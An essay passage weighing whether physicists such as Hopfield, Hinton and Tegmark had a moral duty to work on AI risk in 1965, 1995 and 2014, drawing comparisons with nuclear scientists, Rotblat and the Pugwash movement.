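A company whose factory poisons a river ought to clean it up, even at great expense. A chemist who lives downstream ought to test the water if she can do it in an afternoon and hardly anyone else can, even though she didn't cause the pollution. She has no such duty if the test would take ten years of her life or if a better chemist is already at work, but the company can't be excused so easily.

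People who say that scientists have special responsibilities often combine these two duties. In *The social conscience of scientists*, Rotblat (1999) reports five reasons that the mathematician Michael Atiyah, then president of Pugwash, gave for these responsibilities, and only one of the five concerns causing harm.

| Atiyah's reason | Source of the duty | How it applies to physicists and AI |
|---|---|---|
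| People who create something should care about its consequences | Causing the danger | Only to those who helped to develop AI |
| Scientists understand technical problems better than politicians do | Being able to reduce it | True, but AI researchers usually understand AI better still |
| Scientists can help to solve the problems that arise | Being able to reduce it | Depends on whether their methods carry over |
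| Scientists can warn of dangers from current discoveries | Being able to reduce it | Only to those who follow the discoveries |
| Scientists form an international community | Being able to reduce it | Strongly, because Pugwash already existed |

Atiyah compared making a discovery to having children, and Rees similarly compares scientists who don't care about the effects of their work to parents who don't care what becomes of their adult children. The comparison supports a duty for Hopfield, but not for an astronomer who never worked on neural networks, because parents are responsible only for their own children. The responsibility belongs to the particular physicists who did the research, and a physics prize does not extend it to the rest.

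### Were they the wrong people to ask?

Many people would say that the atomic scientists had a duty because they had built the bomb, a reason that doesn't apply to outsiders to AI. Rees partly agrees. He told the Academy of Achievement that the responsibility once borne by nuclear scientists now falls on "the scientists involved in these other new techniques". In Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*, the mathematician Y Cooper, who studies how deep learning works, likewise presents Rotblat and Meitner as models for AI's own scientists. Meitner had helped to explain fission, but she turned down an invitation to join the Manhattan Project, saying she would have nothing to do with a bomb.

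The objection refutes any claim that all physicists share the builders' duty, but it doesn't apply to the chemist's kind of duty. Some of the best-known campaigners against nuclear weapons had only that kind. Bertrand Russell was a philosopher, and Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Peace Prize after protesting against nuclear tests, was a chemist who had turned down a post on the Manhattan Project.

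Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) sees no particular reason to give much credence to warnings from Hawking or Musk, "as neither is an expert in AI". An example Hinton gave when talking about neural networks could also answer this sort of dismissal. He remembers hearing as a boy about Alfred Wegener, a climatologist who argued that the continents move. Nearly all geologists thought this was rubbish, but Wegener was right. Hinton also tells young researchers, however, that most of their ideas that contradict everyone else will turn out to be wrong. Geologists accepted Wegener's theory in the 1960s, when they had measurements from the sea floor, whereas AI's critics had no comparable measurements in 2014.

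A better reply is that an outsider with one relevant skill can be more useful than an insider without it. A photograph in Glaser's lecture shows American seismologists in Soviet Kazakhstan in July 1986, where they had brought portable instruments to support an end to nuclear testing. To tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, they had to understand earthquakes, but they did not need to know how to build a bomb. For AI, though, somebody first had to identify the relevant skill, which was much harder in 1965 than after neural networks had begun to work.

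Other dangers also needed these scientists' attention. Rees points out that a nuclear war between the superpowers could have killed a billion people. Suppose that in the 1960s the chance of such a war was 1% a year, and that 100 scientists working on arms control could have cut it to 0.99%. In ten years they would have reduced the total risk by about 0.1 percentage points. To do as much good by working on an equally terrible danger from AI, they would have had to lower its eventual chance by the same amount, say from 10% to 9.9%. Nobody can say whether 1,000 person-years of early work on AI risk would have done that, but the scientists could at least see what to do about nuclear tests.

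This is a good excuse for Rotblat, who gave decades to Pugwash, but a poor one for most physicists, who were doing physics research rather than trying to prevent nuclear war. If one of them had switched to AI, the usual loss would have been some research on solids or stars. Physicists still have reason to work on the nuclear danger, however. Glaser's slides show that the number of nuclear weapons is rising for the first time since the Cold War. In July 2025, about 20 Nobel laureates and 60 nuclear experts organised a meeting on preventing nuclear war, according to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025). Two physics laureates, Brian Schmidt and David Gross, had proposed it.

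Famous names can mislead the public as well as alert it. The headline of the 2014 article named only Hawking, although Stuart Russell was the only AI researcher among its four authors. Readers may also mistake a laureate's guess for a calculation. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton puts the chance of human extinction from AI within 30 years at 10% to 20%, but he concedes that nobody knows how to estimate it. In CSER's *How soon will robots take over the world?*, Rees admits that scientists are "rotten forecasters", often worse than science fiction writers.

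Silence would not have solved this problem, since Rutherford's "moonshine" had misled people by reassuring them. Eminent scientists can instead make clear which of their claims rest on expertise. An article in HuffPost proposes the rule that experts "speak as citizens and not as experts" on the economic, social and ethical sides of a policy. Hopfield came close to following it in his Nobel interview, *John J. Hopfield* (2024). He said he worried because people did not understand why the systems were so powerful, and so did not understand how to control them. This worry was about how networks behave, which he knew a great deal about, and he did not put a percentage on the risk.

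Another objection to giving scientists a special role is democratic. Glaser quotes the Swiss playwright Friedrich Dürrenmatt, who wrote in notes to *The Physicists* (1962), "What concerns everyone can only be resolved by everyone." In the play, a physicist hides in an asylum to keep his discoveries from the world, and the doctor in charge copies them. Dürrenmatt is right that everyone should decide what society does with a technology, but it takes specialists to measure what a neural network can do.

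### A physicist in 1965, 1995 and 2014

Hopfield's career covers all three dates. In 1965 he was in his early thirties and had recently arrived at Princeton, where he worked on the physics of solids. He had done nothing to cause a danger from AI. Physicists had invented the transistor, which computers relied on, but if that were enough to create a duty, nearly everyone who had contributed to electronics would have had one.

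A physicist in 1965 also had little ability to reduce the danger. I. J. Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines came out that year, so a curious physicist could have read it, but the useful work was pencil-and-paper theory, which mathematicians were better trained to do. The Cuban missile crisis had happened less than three years earlier. Physicists therefore had no duty of either kind to work on AI at the time. Pugwash could sensibly have spent an afternoon on the subject at one of its conferences, but nobody did wrong by leaving it out.

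By 1995 Hopfield was at the California Institute of Technology and his network was more than a decade old. He had helped to cause whatever would follow, though he could hardly have foreseen it. Hinton distinguishes between guilt over doing something you knew was wrong and regret over work that may turn out badly, but that you would do again in the same circumstances. He says he feels only regret. A person in that position deserves no blame for the invention, but has more reason than other people to keep watching where it leads.

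Hopfield and the other physicists who studied neural networks were also unusually able to help, because they already had the mathematics. Hopfield takes some pride in having brought physicists and biologists into one community. Helping would have meant giving up less than in 1965, because the Cold War was over and the *Bulletin* had moved its clock back to 17 minutes to midnight when it ended. Vernor Vinge had given his warning at a NASA symposium two years before. These few physicists had a weak duty of both kinds. They should have spent some of their time asking how trained networks represent what they learn and what would happen if much larger ones worked, though they did not have to drop their research. Other physicists had no such duty, since they had neither caused the danger nor acquired the skills.

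By 2014 the situation had changed. Image recognition had improved dramatically, the arguments about badly chosen goals had been in print for years, and it was easy to see how few institutes were working on them. Money and respected organisers were scarce, and a well-known physicist could help to supply them. Scientists with the standing to bring AI researchers together, or with skills that fitted the problem, had a duty to look into it, because doing so would take only weeks and few others could do it as well. Tegmark did much more than that. But the article's appeal to "all of us" was too broad. Other scientists, such as a specialist in superfluids, did nothing wrong if they read the article, thought about it and returned to their own research.

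Hopfield turned 81 in the summer of 2014. He worried in 2024 because nobody properly understood the networks, but that was just as true ten years earlier, and he could easily have said so then. It would be unreasonable to ask more of a man his age who had made one early contribution. People like Hinton had a greater duty. Hinton had joined Google and was causing the danger by making the networks more capable, and he was also among the people best able to study it.

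Physicists who go to work for AI companies take on that heavier duty. Rotblat quotes Hans Bethe telling weapons scientists that they could still influence events by "withholding their skills". Hopfield could not have done this in 1965, because nobody building AI was asking for his skills.
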